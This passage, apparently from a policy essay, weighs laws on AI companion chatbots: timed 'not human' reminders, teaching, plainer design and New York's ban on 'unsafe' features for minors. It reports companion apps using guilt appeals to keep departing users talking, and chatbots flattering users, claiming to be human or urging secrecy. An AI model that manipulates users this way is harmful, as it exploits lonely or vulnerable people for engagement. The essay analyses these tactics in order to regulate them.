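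Campos-Castillo adds a rarer danger, that a vulnerable user might respond to a reminder with thoughts of suicide, hoping to join the chatbot in its own reality. She points to the final message of one young person who died. One message is not enough to establish that reminders cause such thoughts, and that young person's wish may have had nothing to do with a reminder. In the interview with Higley, she says it is also unclear whether an interest in alternate realities led two teenagers into risky chatbot use, or whether stress and poor mental health caused both. Still, reminder laws apply to very large numbers of people, so even a rare harm of this kind would be a strong reason against them.

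Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on the wording and timing of reminders, including when a company should pause them, but they do not ask legislators to abolish reminders. New York's reminder requirement makes no exception for a user in an emotional crisis, although the state separately requires companies to refer suicidal users to help.

### The argument for reminders

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accepts that users know they are talking to AI. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, he says that people still start to treat it like a human, and that a reminder "interrupts that process". This answers the objection that reminders give users no new information. It also fits Reeves and Nass's view that people can resist social responses to a machine, but only with an effort that is hard to keep up, because a reminder reduces the effort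 needed.

In the closest test of this idea, the red-flag reminder that Rozendaal and colleagues showed to children made no detectable difference. However, the groups were small, and children watching a Nutella advertisement are not much like adults in a long conversation with a chatbot.

Reminders may also help by making people pause, regardless of the wording. Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State* lists New York's notices under the heading "Interrupt extended use", and California's notices must suggest a break. A user interrupted late at night may notice the time and go to bed without becoming any less attached to the chatbot. If most of the benefit comes from the pause, a message that only suggested a break would keep that benefit without telling lonely users that they aren't talking to a person.

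Some users need the information, including children who believe that somebody lives in the device. Studies of Reddit posts or of adults who chose an AI partner cannot show how common such children are. The Commission's guidelines require a chatbot to disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks, or whenever the conversation suggests that the person may be mistaken. That seems better than reminders on a timer, because it informs people when they are confused and leaves everyone else alone, but it depends on the chatbot recognising confusion.

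Finally, a company can add a notice in an afternoon, and adults remain free to use the product as they like. If the notices did no harm, even a small benefit would justify them. The disagreement over distress therefore matters a great deal, and a trial could largely settle it.

### A trial that reminders still need

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned companion users to receive reminders and then measured their attachment. Higley's interview and the university's announcement both describe such research as a priority, but legislatures have passed laws since February 2026 without waiting for it.

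A useful trial would compare no message with at least three alternatives: one stating that the chatbot is not human, one suggesting a break, and one doing both. Like a trial of teaching, it would need to recruit people who already use a companion chatbot and record distress as well as closeness and hours of use. Companies could run one easily, because reminder laws already require them to choose a wording and let them decide much of it.

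Researchers may also get a natural experiment from Oregon and Washington, neighbouring states whose laws take effect on the same day. Of the two laws, only Washington's will entitle adults to reminders every three hours. If reminders weaken attachment, Washington users should become less attached over 2027 than similar users in Oregon. The comparison will be imperfect. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* describes Washington's law as more prescriptive than Oregon's in other ways too, and a company may find it simpler to show the same notices in both states.

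California's data will not help much in judging whether reminders work. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but not what happened after a reminder.

### Teaching instead of telling

Some politicians prefer education to restrictions. In 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain kinds of harm. In his veto message, quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), he argued that the bill might lead to a total ban for minors, and that adolescents should learn "what AI is, how it functions", and how to check its output for bias and misinformation.

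This is close to the common assumption. Newsom's list covers how the models work and reliance on their answers, but it does not specifically mention how a companion chatbot keeps a lonely teenager talking. The lessons tested so far lowered trust more clearly than they lowered ratings of how human the models seemed, and none of those trials measured attachment.

Teaching puts most of the burden on users, while companies don't have to change anything. Schools have to find time for the lesson, and a 14-year-old then has to remember it while reading chatbot messages that beg her not to leave. But a lesson can cover products that regulators don't know about, and it doesn't require anyone to prove their age.

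### Making the chatbot less human

Diefenbach and Ullrich, and also Bhat and Long, propose that designers instead remove some of what makes a chatbot seem human. For example, a chatbot could reply at once instead of pretending to type, and write "this app has stored a note about your sister" instead of "I was thinking about your sister". The message about the stored note gives the user a little influence knowledge at the moment it applies.

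The evidence that design affects how people feel is stronger than the evidence that reminders do. The warm chatbot Kai raised parasocial interaction scores in the German study, though the human-like chatbots that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested affected friendship only in some countries. Both experiments used short first conversations, so they do not show what happens when a company later makes a chatbot less warm.

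The grief over GPT-4o suggests that making a chatbot plainer can hurt people who are already attached to it, so plainer design is easier to defend for new products and new users. It also takes warmth away from people who want it and understand what they are getting. Companies bear the burden first, because they may lose customers to rivals with warmer chatbots unless a rule binds them all.

### Limits on what companions may do

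New York has gone furthest in turning such ideas into law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second companion law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) defines twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature that companies may not offer to minors. Under its terms, a chatbot may not:

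- suggest that it is human, is alive or feels human emotions
- imply that it has a personal relationship with the user
- make emotional appeals, or flatter the user
- ask about the user's emotions unprompted
- use personal information that the user gave it more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session
- encourage the user to keep the conversations secret

The rest of the list covers sexual content, self-harm and similar dangers. The law applies to companion apps and most other chatbots that hold a continuing conversation, with exceptions for narrow business tools. Companies face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The older reminder rule still applies.

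California instead passed a law that limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law, which was signed on 10 September 2026 and is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). *Senate Bill No. 1119* (California Legislature, 2026) also amends the section of SB 243 that contains the reminders, but as an ordinary statute it cannot take effect before January 2027, so the original reminder rules still apply. Oregon's new law will stop chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors (MultiState, *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*).

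The evidence is strongest for banning companion apps from manipulating users who try to leave. The audit that De Freitas describes found such tactics in five of six apps, and they made people stay longer. A ban would remove a known cause of longer use without requiring users to recognise or remember anything, and users would probably not miss being made to feel guilty.

The other limits have less support. Nobody seems to have tested New York's 12-hour rule on memory, for instance. It would probably weaken some bonds, since one man in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* told his companion less once it kept forgetting things. But it could also stop a tutoring program from remembering that a pupil is dyslexic. The rule about seeming human covers both fictional characters and real people, so a history teacher might not be able to have a chatbot answer questions as Napoleon.

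The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* made a similar objection before the law passed, arguing that the definitions were too broad and would in effect ban minors from useful tools. Business groups have an interest in saying so, but Justine Gluck, an independent analyst at the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, made a milder version of the same argument. She told Levy that some categories are vague, so it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins. A cautious company might respond by excluding minors altogether.

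The age rules also affect adults. In New York, a company may offer the listed features only to users whose age it has checked, and it cannot take a user's word for being an adult. In California, operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). An adult who confides in a chatbot because it feels private may therefore have to prove his age, and perhaps his identity, before it will say anything affectionate. To limit the loss of privacy, New York requires companies to delete the information immediately after the check and to offer at least one method that keeps the user anonymous or doesn't require government identification.

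### Whether attachment is the right target

New York's new law treats a simulated relationship with a child as unsafe even if the chatbot is kind and the child is happy. California's time limits and alerts instead aim to prevent consequences such as overuse and self-harm. The Commission's guidelines mention "emotional attachments or dependencies" together, as though both carried the same risk.

One reason to reduce attachment itself is that the chatbot is a product that a company can change or shut down. Users can suffer when that happens, as they did after the Replika and ChatGPT updates. Attached users are also easier to influence, because they trust the chatbot more and take more personal questions to it. They may also spend evenings on the chatbot that they would otherwise spend with people.

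Users may also get less comfort from chatbots than they think. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

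But that trial does not show that the chatbot did any harm. Guingrich and Graziano likewise found that using Replika for three weeks had no overall effect, good or bad, on people's social lives. The students in the trial also had not chosen to use a chatbot, and a student surrounded by potential friends has a better alternative to one than a housebound widower does. Attachment and dependency also do not always go together, and they did not in the experiment by Chandra and colleagues.

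People who want to target only harmful attachment can also point to users such as the woman with borderline personality disorder, who says that talking to Solin leaves her more energy for her human friends. A measure that made her care less about Solin might leave her worse off. She is an adult who knows what Solin is, and her account is some evidence that the bond does not harm her. A legislator who wanted to override her judgement would need evidence that it harms her in a way she cannot see.

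This narrower aim is hard to achieve because the same features often produce both the comfort and the harm. A companion that remembers a user's divorce consoles her better, but she is also hurt more when an update erases that memory. A company also can't easily tell from a chat log whether someone talks for three hours because he can't stop or because he is enjoying himself.

For adults, the narrower aim still has more support. There is direct evidence that guilt appeals keep people talking and that sudden changes distress them, but much less evidence that a bond is harmful without such causes. Some of the harm can also be remedied without interfering with the bond, for example by giving longer notice before a shutdown or a right to export the conversations and settings that users already copy by hand. Children are a harder case. They are less able to judge how a companion affects them, and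 a mistaken rule does less harm if it only delays a child's first AI friend by a few years than if it takes away a chatbot that was the only one the child was willing to tell that something was wrong.
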